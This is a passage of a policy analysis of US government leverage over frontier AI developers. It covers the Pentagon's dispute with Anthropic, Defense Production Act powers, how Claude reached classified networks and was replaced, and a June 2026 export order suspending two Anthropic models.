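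However, the majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. If a model's unpredictability and a lack of trust in its maker are enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude almost any AI developer it fell out with.

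For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and exclude it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling protects the rest of Anthropic's business. On 13 October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

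The court had not ruled on the request for a rehearing by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but a rehearing would put the Pentagon's only win in doubt.

### What the Act contains

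Neither court had to decide what the DPA would have allowed, because nobody issued an order under it. Congress passed the Act in the first year of the Korean War, and only Titles I, III and VII of the original seven remain. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes what each one does.

Title VII contains definitions and general provisions, including the power to gather information. President Biden relied on that power for the reporting rules in his 2023 order. A brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that the order was an overreach because earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible supply and production crises, whereas Biden was using it to regulate a technology.

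Title III provides money through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. The Trump administration has used it freely. In October 2026, it announced up to $150 million for oil refineries (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA funds for the 2027 fiscal year, well over half of it for chemicals, critical materials and munitions. The government could use Title III to help pay for a data centre, but not to force anyone to sell computing time.

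Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president compel a company to fill the government's orders before anyone else's and to accept contracts it would rather decline. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks the national defence needs.

Priority orders are routine in defence procurement, including for software and IT services, but allocation is rare. The government used it in the Korean War to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian factories, and during the coronavirus pandemic to redirect medical supplies. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who found that presidents had barely used the allocation power since Korea. Baker thinks the broad wording is the kind that government lawyers add to a bill unnoticed.

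Title II, which would have mattered most for AI, allowed the president to requisition property for defence, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. Today's Act therefore gives no basis for seizing a data centre or a copy of a model's weights. Under Title I, the owner keeps the machines but can't refuse the government as a customer. To seize them, a president would need another statute, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

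### Four demands, from easiest to hardest to defend

Title I's reach depends on what the government asks for. For Rozenshtein, the central questions are whether the Act lets the president compel a company to supply something it does not already make and, if that is doubtful, whether a particular demand is for an existing product or a new one.

The Defense Production Act is unclear on whether a company must make something new. Federal agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, have taken the broad view that the government can make companies accept orders for goods they don't ordinarily supply. Baker argues that if Congress had meant this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law", which it isn't.

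The Commerce Department's regulation on priority orders, 15 C.F.R. § 700.13, tends to support Baker's position. It allows a company to reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". But as Rozenshtein puts it, this protection applies "unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise". The department answers to the president, who wants the order filled.

Courts also apply the major questions doctrine, refusing to read vast powers into ambiguous laws. The Supreme Court recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The DPA is less vulnerable to this doctrine than most laws, because Congress clearly meant it to let presidents direct parts of the economy. The government's legal risk grows as its demands move away from speeding up delivery of existing goods.

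#### Priority in the queue

The easiest demand to defend is that Anthropic serve the Pentagon's requests to Claude before those of other customers. The government's power to demand priority is well established, and the Pentagon would be getting the same product as everyone else. Such an order would give the Pentagon faster access when capacity was short, but Anthropic's usage policy would still apply, so the order would not have settled the dispute.

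#### Allocation of data-centre capacity

The wording of the Act, which includes "facilities" as well as services, gives good support to an order for a share of a company's computing capacity. Computing time is also an existing product that cloud companies rent out, so Baker's objection hardly applies. The order would usually go to a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, because Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their hardware.

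According to the Congressional Research Service, the president would first have to find that the resource is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The first finding would probably be easy to support for AI chips. The second is harder, because the government can rent computing power and could afford a great deal of it. It would need to show that renting enough, quickly enough, would seriously disrupt the market.

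The outcome of such a case would probably depend on the size of the order. If the government ordered 200,000 H100-equivalents for its own use, that would be about a sixth of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. Taking it all from Anthropic's supply would badly hurt the company. Spread across the five leading developers, the order would take about 3% of their compute, and they might not fight it. Hastings-Woodhouse raises the possibility of an order large enough to stop private companies from training frontier models, which would be the sort of sweeping claim of authority that invites the major questions doctrine. Nobody has tested any of this, and the Korean War precedents concern metal, which is much easier to divide up than a working computer cluster.

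#### Claude without the contractual limits

Rozenshtein thinks this was the demand most likely at issue in February, and that the legal question is close. The government could argue that Claude without the usage policy is the same model, with the same weights, on different terms. The strongest statutory basis for its case is the allocation power, which lets the president set conditions. The priority rules help the government less, because a company may normally reject a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, again unless Commerce intervenes.

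Anthropic would answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, does not think either side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein gives the government a slight edge because the Act's wording on allocation is so broad.

Facts that came out in the California case strengthen the government's argument that this is an existing product. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the Pentagon usage policy, so removing it would have changed a document but not the software. However, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from", which would hurt the government's case if he must later prove that the country can't meet its needs without Claude.

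#### Forced retraining

The hardest demand to defend is that Anthropic train a new version of Claude without its built-in safeguards. A defence official described something close to this, telling Axios that the idea was to make Anthropic adapt the model to the Pentagon's needs "without any safeguards". The government's one textual argument is that the Act's definition of services includes developing a "critical technology item". But a retrained model looks much more like a new product than the old model under a new contract does. The regulation, Baker's reading and the major questions doctrine all count against the government here.

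Rozenshtein compares the Pentagon's demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request because Congress had chosen not to grant the power. The Pentagon would start from a stronger position because the FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that only fills gaps. But the Pentagon would also face a constitutional problem because, if training a model is expression, the government would be forcing Anthropic to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court has protected some algorithmic choices about content, though several justices question how far that protection goes.

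Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would also be difficult in practice. The Pentagon told the courts that it could not trust Anthropic to leave Claude unchanged, and a company retraining its model under threat of prosecution would hardly be more trustworthy. Officials could test the retrained model before using it, as they already do with each new Claude model, but they would still depend on Anthropic's staff to do the work well.

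### Whether a threat works without being carried out

Rozenshtein wrote the day after the ultimatum that Hegseth did not need a winning case, only a threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour, and that the legal uncertainty might even be the point. Baker makes the same observation about the DPA in general, that simply having a power available can give the government enough leverage to get results through consultation.

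The threat did not make Anthropic accept the clause. The company refused it before the deadline and still had no agreement when Hegseth signed the designation. One reason may be that a DPA order was the less frightening of his two threats. Rozenshtein and Bullock expected Anthropic to comply with such an order under protest, since refusal carries criminal penalties, and ask a court to suspend it. A court can do so within days.

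The designation could cost Anthropic much more. In court, the company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. The Pentagon carried out this more damaging threat but did not get the clause that way either, although Michael's email of 4 March suggests that it may have come close.

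The effect on other companies is harder to judge. Several leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before 24 February, and xAI had accepted them for classified work, so the ultimatum can't have caused those agreements. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of Trump's order, but the Pentagon had already been speeding up its talks with OpenAI and Google. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. A company that gave in out of fear would have little reason to disclose it, so the public record probably understates how well such threats work.

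The Pentagon had wanted wider access to Claude, but its main legal victory gave it the right to do without Claude. By April, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how the government could use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. Wanting that model weakens the government's threats against Anthropic, at least while the government can't build an equivalent itself.

### An Act that keeps expiring

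Most of the DPA's powers are temporary, and Congress has to keep renewing them. They lapsed in autumn 2025, and the renewals since then have been short. One ran to 30 September 2026, the expiry date the Congressional Research Service gave in mid-August. By 18 September the expiry date had moved to December 2026, according to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026). The October announcement of refinery money is consistent with the later date. If the powers lapse again, a threat like Hegseth's will have no legal force until Congress restores them.

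Congress is unlikely to let the Act lapse permanently. A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for H.R. 7688, which would extend it to September 2031. The bill would also narrow Title I, which the president can now use whenever he thinks it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", subject to the findings on scarcity. Under the bill, he could use Title I's priority powers only to address a national emergency he has declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency.

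If that rule had been in force in February, Trump would have had to declare an emergency that the order to Anthropic addressed. A dispute over contract terms would not have been enough. This is a modest obstacle, because a president can declare an emergency without anyone's consent, but he would have to do it publicly and defend the order's connection to the emergency in court. No senator had introduced a companion bill by mid-August.

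Trump seems content with the law as it is. Phillips reports that in September Trump said the government could already deal with AI threats through the DPA and existing national security laws, while experts warned that nobody had tested these tools against frontier models. The DPA had about three months left to run at the time, and it is better suited to making companies produce things than to stopping them.

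The administration has nevertheless used the Act to hold goods back. In July Trump delegated authority under it to restrict exports of recoverable critical minerals (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Delegates Defense Production Act Authority*, 2026). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general-purpose economic tool under an ever-expanding definition of national defence. The administration is clearly willing to use the Act, even for refineries and scrap minerals, so it is more telling that it has not publicly used Title I to compel an AI company, even during a bitter dispute with one.

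### Compute requisition: level 1

Compute requisition scores 1, as it has since the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's recommendation in November 2024. Hegseth's threat does not raise the score. He had far more power to act than the commission, but his threat concerned the terms on which Anthropic supplied a model, and he did not ask for chips or data-centre time. The designation does not raise the score either, because it restricted what the Pentagon and its contractors could buy and gave the state no computing power.

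The government does not have to announce priority orders. The Pentagon regularly uses them for IT services, and some may already cover ordinary cloud computing. An order that moves a routine server contract up the queue is too small to raise the score. The score would rise to 2 if the government used Title I to take a large block of AI chips or data-centre capacity ahead of private customers, even for a few months. It would rise to 3 if cloud companies routinely had to reserve a share of their capacity for the government.

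## Frontier models inside the US military and intelligence agencies

In February 2026 Claude was the only AI model in the US military's classified systems, Axios reported. By October the Pentagon had dropped it and was using models from four other companies. The government can evidently change suppliers. It is less clear whether any of these contracts gives it capability it would keep if all the suppliers left, or only access to their models.

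### What the contracts bought

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed agreements with four frontier developers, first OpenAI and then Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million under each agreement, but it committed just under $2 million when it announced OpenAI's. Anthropic's agreement covered integrating AI into the department's work.

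These are small sums for the companies. The full $200 million would pay for about a day and a half of the computing power OpenAI has committed to buying in 2026. The Pentagon is a prestigious customer, but it isn't a main funder of frontier AI development and can't expect the influence of one.

The military had also started using the models before the awards. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users, since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It got the model through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, such as the software company Palantir.

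The Pentagon uses GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform, for everyday work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added models from OpenAI and xAI around the end of August 2026. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) includes interviews with officials who use the platform. One won't see staff whose work hasn't been through AI at least once. Another pays for Claude at home and finishes in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, this official could not connect other software to the models, build agents (AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks) or use AI inside an email inbox. What users can do may differ between units, since the platform's task force was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July. Even so, government access to a frontier model can be much worse than what the developer sells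 to the public.

xAI and then OpenAI reached agreements for classified networks in 2026. OpenAI said it had sought protections like Anthropic's against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but later had to amend its agreement, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Google took longer to reach an agreement. Axios reported in February that Google would have to allow "all lawful purposes", the condition Anthropic had refused. Google presumably agreed, since the Pentagon was using its models in place of Claude by October.

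### How a model reaches a classified network

Anthropic's lawsuits brought out an unusually detailed account of how Claude got onto military systems. The process had six steps.

1. Anthropic trained a special version. Claude Gov handles classified material that the commercial model may refuse to work with, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).
2. The government vetted the company and the product. Anthropic needed Top Secret clearances for its facilities and staff, and Claude needed separate cloud authorisations even for sensitive unclassified data.
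3. Anthropic handed the model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. A cloud provider hosted it, in this case Amazon Web Services.
4. The cloud provider and the Pentagon tested it. They gave it prompts that resembled real tasks and compared its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic responded to their feedback but did not run or supervise the tests.
5. The model went into service and stayed exactly as it was. Anthropic could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not block anything.
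6. For an update, Anthropic had to train a new model to replace the old one, and the tests began again. An Anthropic executive's sworn statement, quoted in AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), adds that both the government and the cloud provider had to approve any update.

This account comes largely from Anthropic's witnesses, and the company had good reason to look powerless because the Pentagon was accusing it of being a potential saboteur. But the government had just as good a reason to contradict the witnesses, and in California it offered no evidence against their account. Amodei's remarks outside court are consistent with that account. The Next Web reported in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

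Once the model was running, its weights were on Amazon's machines, inside a network that the government controlled and Anthropic could not enter. Amazon was not a neutral custodian, because its cloud division owns at least a tenth of Anthropic. The Cairo Review argues that developers, cloud providers and governments may come to share power over frontier models, and this arrangement already looks like an example.

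Anthropic's influence came almost entirely before delivery, when it decided what the model would refuse to do. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and the agency depended on Anthropic and its partners to fix the problem. The designers of a military version can avoid many such refusals, but only if the developer agrees to train the model differently.

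Other companies may be more involved in their deployments. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" for OpenAI's deployment, which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". If OpenAI operates that layer itself, it is more involved in the system's operation than Anthropic ever was.

### Four tests of transfer

Four tests show how much control over a model has passed to the government. The first is whether the government has a copy of the weights that it can run without anyone's permission. The second is whether it has the right to retrain the model, not just to write instructions for it or build software around it. The third is whether it employs people who could do the retraining well. The fourth is whether the service would continue if the vendor left.

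The table applies them to Claude in Maven, the military's targeting system, and to Mythos at the NSA. It also includes Nemotron, a family of Nvidia models that the Pentagon now uses. Nemotron is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights.

| Test | Claude in Maven | Mythos at the NSA | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody of the weights | Largely yes, on a contractor's cloud | Not public | Yes |
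| Right to modify | No | No sign of it | Yes |
| Government staff able to modify it | No sign of them | No sign of them | No sign of them |
| Service if the vendor leaves | Yes, but no new versions | Depends on custody | Yes, but no new versions |

#### Claude in Maven

The Maven Smart System is Palantir's product, and Claude was one component of it. In *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026), Sankar, the company's chief technology officer, says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can do it with AI in four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that cuts the labour from about 4,000 hours to four. Sankar sells the system, and he did not say how much of the saving comes from the language model rather than the rest of the software. He also says that the AI does not pick the targets.

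The Pentagon was in a strong position on custody because Anthropic could not reach the copy of Claude in use, and so could not have withdrawn it in the middle of a war. The software would have kept working after a break between them, whether or not the Pentagon had a legal right to keep using it.

The Pentagon had no comparable power to change Claude. If its engineers had had the ability and the right to retrain the model, Hegseth would have had little reason to threaten Anthropic with the Defense Production Act. Palantir's engineers could do valuable work connecting Claude to maps, databases and planning tools, but this did not change the model itself.

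A frozen copy of a model also becomes outdated quickly. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, who spent a few years doing technical work at a frontier developer, calls a model obtained under compulsion "a depreciating asset". The essay estimates that such a model falls behind the frontier within a quarter, and that within a year it may be behind what capable hobbyists can run at home. It also estimates that American developers were about seven months ahead of Chinese developers in early 2026. On that estimate, a military that kept the same frozen American model for seven months would be about level with China's newest.

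A model's age matters less for some jobs than for others. A model that summarises logistics reports is still useful a year later, while one that looks for weaknesses in an adversary's software may soon face defenders who have a better model.

#### Mythos at the NSA

In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing two sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model, even though the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 organisations, only 12 of which it named publicly, because it considered the model's offensive cyber abilities too dangerous for wider release. Most users other than the NSA were scanning their own systems for security holes.

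By June, the Financial Times was reporting that about half a dozen Anthropic staff were embedded in the NSA, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. Curry (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* that the engineers were showing NSA officials how to use Mythos and building custom applications. According to The Cairo Review, the agency was reportedly using Mythos to help find vulnerabilities in Chinese networks.

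Having a company's engineers inside a spy agency is probably closer to ordinary contracting than to the start of a merger. CPO Magazine quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who says that cleared contractors have always worked next to government operators in offensive cyber programmes. In his words, "The tool changed. The operating model did not." The small number of engineers supports his view. Half a dozen are teaching people to use a finished model, whereas the government project Aschenbrenner describes has a core team of a few hundred researchers.

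The arrangement could still teach NSA staff some skills. After a year with Anthropic's engineers, they may be able to build applications and judge where the model fails on their own. That would make the agency a better customer, but it would not teach them to train a successor, because nothing in the reports suggests that the engineers brought Anthropic's training methods with them.

It is harder to judge who holds the model's weights, because all the reporting relies on anonymous sources and none of it establishes where the weights are. An intelligence agency would be reluctant to send details of its foreign targets through a company's ordinary commercial service, so a copy on a classified network seems likely. If Anthropic delivered that copy the same way as Claude Gov, the NSA could keep using that version after the engineers left.

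### How long it took to replace Claude

The president's order of 27 February required every federal agency to stop using the same supplier at once, whether or not it was ready. This was close to a natural experiment, since the time each agency took is a rough measure of how much it depended on Claude.

Civilian agencies quickly stopped using Anthropic's models. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, suspended them on its shared AI platform straight away. The government's personnel office immediately blocked Claude, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. An office that uses a chatbot to draft and summarise can switch to another or do without one for a while.

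Classified systems took far longer. Trump had allowed six months, and a Pentagon memorandum of 5 March allowed 180 days. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The military had officially declared the model a security risk but was still using it in the war. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the military was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements in classified systems.

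On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven, he said, had switched "months ago". The Pentagon had therefore narrowly missed both of its deadlines. On 11 October, seven and a half months after the order, Sankar said on television that the replacement was complete and had had no operational impact.

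Both men had reasons to call the change painless. Michael had written the memorandum that justified cutting Anthropic off, and Sankar said in the same interview that the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. Neither offered measurements. Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. That may well be true, but some of the preference could be for a newer model over an older one, since a deployed Claude does not change and the Pentagon was unlikely to install new versions from a supplier it was removing.

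The cost of the migration does not appear to be public. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and saved what it would have spent under it, but it had to test several new models, connect them to existing software and retrain users during a war. It also gave up access to later versions of Claude on its classified networks, which may have been the largest loss and is the hardest to measure.

Other private companies filled the gap, and no government laboratory is among the replacements. Sankar listed xAI, OpenAI, Google and open-weight models such as Nemotron, and said that application builders choose which model to use. Smaller firms benefited too. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, found that defence AI start-ups were suddenly taking calls from generals and wealthy investors.

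Nemotron is the partial exception to this dependence. Because its weights are published, the Pentagon can keep a copy indefinitely and retrain it without asking permission. If the Pentagon assembled a team that could do this well, it would pass all four tests for that model. It would still rely on Nvidia or another developer for the next model, and the strongest models of late 2026 are not open-weight.

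### Does dependence favour the company or the state?

There are two opposite views on whether the military's dependence on frontier models gives more power to the government or to developers. jhallard thinks developers keep the real power, because the government needs a steady supply of new models and can't produce them by force. In the confrontation jhallard's essay imagines, the Pentagon obtains the latest Claude without contractual limits, but the model refuses some tasks. The Pentagon then compels Anthropic to retrain it. Retraining takes twice as long as usual, three or four important researchers leave within a month, investors become nervous, and the state ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

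The Cairo Review lists military dependence among its triggers for tighter control and predicts that this dependence will bring the companies closer to the state. Developers would remain private but come to resemble defence contractors, with security-cleared staff, classified projects and a duty to put the government first in a crisis.

The replacement of Claude counts against a simple version of jhallard's argument. Anthropic was the only supplier in classified systems during a period of military operations, about as strong a position as a vendor can have. This kept the Pentagon negotiating, but it did not accept Anthropic's terms, and within months it had found other suppliers. Michael now says it is a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever makes it. With several suppliers connected to the same software, it will be easier for the Pentagon to drop the next company that refuses a condition.

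The NSA's behaviour suggests the opposite, since it reportedly obtained an exemption to keep using Mythos. One source had told Axios in February that Claude was ahead of its rivals in offensive cyber work and other military applications. The government made an exception to its ban where Anthropic had a clear technical lead, but removed Claude where rivals were good enough.

A developer's leverage therefore seems to come more from having a better model than from already being installed. Being installed gave Anthropic about as much time as it took to test and connect a substitute. A technical lead can give a developer more leverage, but only until a competitor catches up. In 2026 that often took weeks or months, so no single developer can count on keeping a lead. The developers as a group are in a stronger position, because the Pentagon can play them off against each other but still needs at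 least one of them.

There is also some evidence of state direction. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to suit national security users, and the Pentagon has made "any lawful use" its standard condition for AI contracts. These are real concessions about how companies adapt and supply their models, but the last stage described in The Cairo Review would go much further, with the government telling a developer what to train next or how to divide its computing power.

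The armed forces could also become more dependent on commercial models in general, which changing suppliers won't fix. If one planner with AI really does the work of 50, they will be tempted to cut the other 49. After a few years, they might be unable to plan at the same pace without a commercial model. They would then have a much stronger motive to demand guarantees from the whole industry, and the companies would have more bargaining power if they ever refused together.

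### Access: level 3; capability: level 1

The government's access to frontier models is at level 3 on the scale of 0 to 4. Military and intelligence agencies use them routinely, under standing contracts, on both classified and unclassified networks. Access arguably reached that level by mid-2025. Additional suppliers made it more secure in 2026, but it did not rise to level 4 because the government still can't obtain the next version of a leading model without the company that makes it.

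These contracts leave capability at level 1, where the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 recommendation put it. None is known to have funded a frontier training run directed by officials, or to have given the government the right to retrain a leading closed model. If a future agreement included that right, the next sign would be a team of government employees who had used it.

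## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

The Pentagon's contracts let it use models but gave it no say over who else could. Export law can give the government that say, and the Commerce Department has tried to use it twice. The department first wrote a general rule on model weights but never enforced it. Then, in June 2026, it sent a letter that took two Anthropic models off the market worldwide for more than two weeks.

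### The diffusion rule

In the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, published a rule known as the AI diffusion rule, which mostly concerned chips. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) explains that exporters would have needed permission to send advanced AI chips to any country. The rule set easy terms for 18 allies and partners and capped exports to most other countries. Exporters could expect a refusal for China and other countries under an American arms embargo.

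The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also added an entry to the export control list, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced models whose developers keep them private. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, these would have been the first export controls on model weights. A developer would have needed a licence to put a copy of such a model in a Brazilian data centre, unless an exception applied. A Brazilian customer who used the same model over the internet, on American servers, would not have received the weights. The entry left out open-weight models because nobody can control the spread of a file once it is public.

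BIS argued that more capable models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyber operations. It gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply so that they could study the rule and comment on it, citing the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs the department to make its rules "transparent, predictable, and timely".

Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officials to ignore it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security complained of "burdensome new regulatory requirements" and promised a replacement. Lawyers writing in June 2026 disagreed about whether to call the rule rescinded or merely unenforced. Either way, no company ever had to comply with its control on weights,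 and the episode was a clear step back towards leaving such decisions to companies.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Anthropic received the export order in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers that some of Fable's safeguards could be bypassed. Officials considered the bypass dangerous, but Anthropic considered it minor.

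Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, "until further notice". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). (Spencer Fane, a law firm, represented a customer that sued over the order.)

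The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check anyone's nationality in real time. An online account typically comes with an email address and a payment card, but no proof of nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that many requests come from other companies' software. A business might have built Fable into a coding tool that its staff used in several countries, and Anthropic would not have known who was using it. So Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

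Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access. The UK's AI Security Institute, an allied government's testing body, lost access while evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Talks began at once, and Anthropic's technical staff were at the Commerce Department by 15 June. The government then gave way in two steps.

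| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | A small group of partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, reportedly about 100 |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

Lutnick's letter of 26 June lifted the licence requirement on Mythos for Anthropic's foreign staff, and for organisations named in an annex and their foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For four days, a cabinet secretary chose which individual organisations could use a private company's best model.

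On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. In his letter, which Reuters saw, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal.

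Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's side of the arrangement more fully. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to powerful models, staff to work with government testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. The allocation would give the government some computing power, though Anthropic did not publish the amount. Anthropic offered the compute, so this was not requisition, but it made the offer while trying to end a ban.

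From 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos to anyone. But it said it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners, American and foreign, should get the model.

### How a letter creates a licence requirement

For most export controls, BIS publishes a list of sensitive goods, software and technology, and exporters check their products against it. BIS can bypass the list by notifying a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that particular exports now need a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public notice or comment. The company may apply for a licence, but it breaks the law if it exports without one.

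Officials have sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* adds that the letters often come before a broader public rule. Before the June 2026 order, officials had never used one to cover every foreign national in the world.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a regulation that applies when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an export control expert told Reuters the department had never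 used this power.

The order reached people inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. If an Indian engineer on a temporary visa opens a controlled design file in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents. The diffusion rule's worldwide licence for chips and chip technology had exempted deemed exports, but Lutnick's letter expressly included them.

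### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who analysed the threat to use the Defense Production Act, wrote about the export order three days after it arrived. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might claim to control: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

Its claim is strongest for weights, because they are the technology itself and a foreign employee who works with them directly has probably received a release of it. But a control on weights would hardly have affected Anthropic's customers, because the weights stay on the company's servers. It would mostly have shut out researchers, possibly including some of those needed to fix the problem that worried officials.

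Access is much harder to fit into export law, because a customer sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the code. BIS stated in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that these opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote his letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

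Congress also seems to have assumed that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Lutnick's critics ask why anyone would need the bill if the department could already do this. The question is fair, but it doesn't settle the matter, because legislators sometimes write bills to confirm a disputed power, and courts are wary of interpreting an old law in light of a bill that has not become law.

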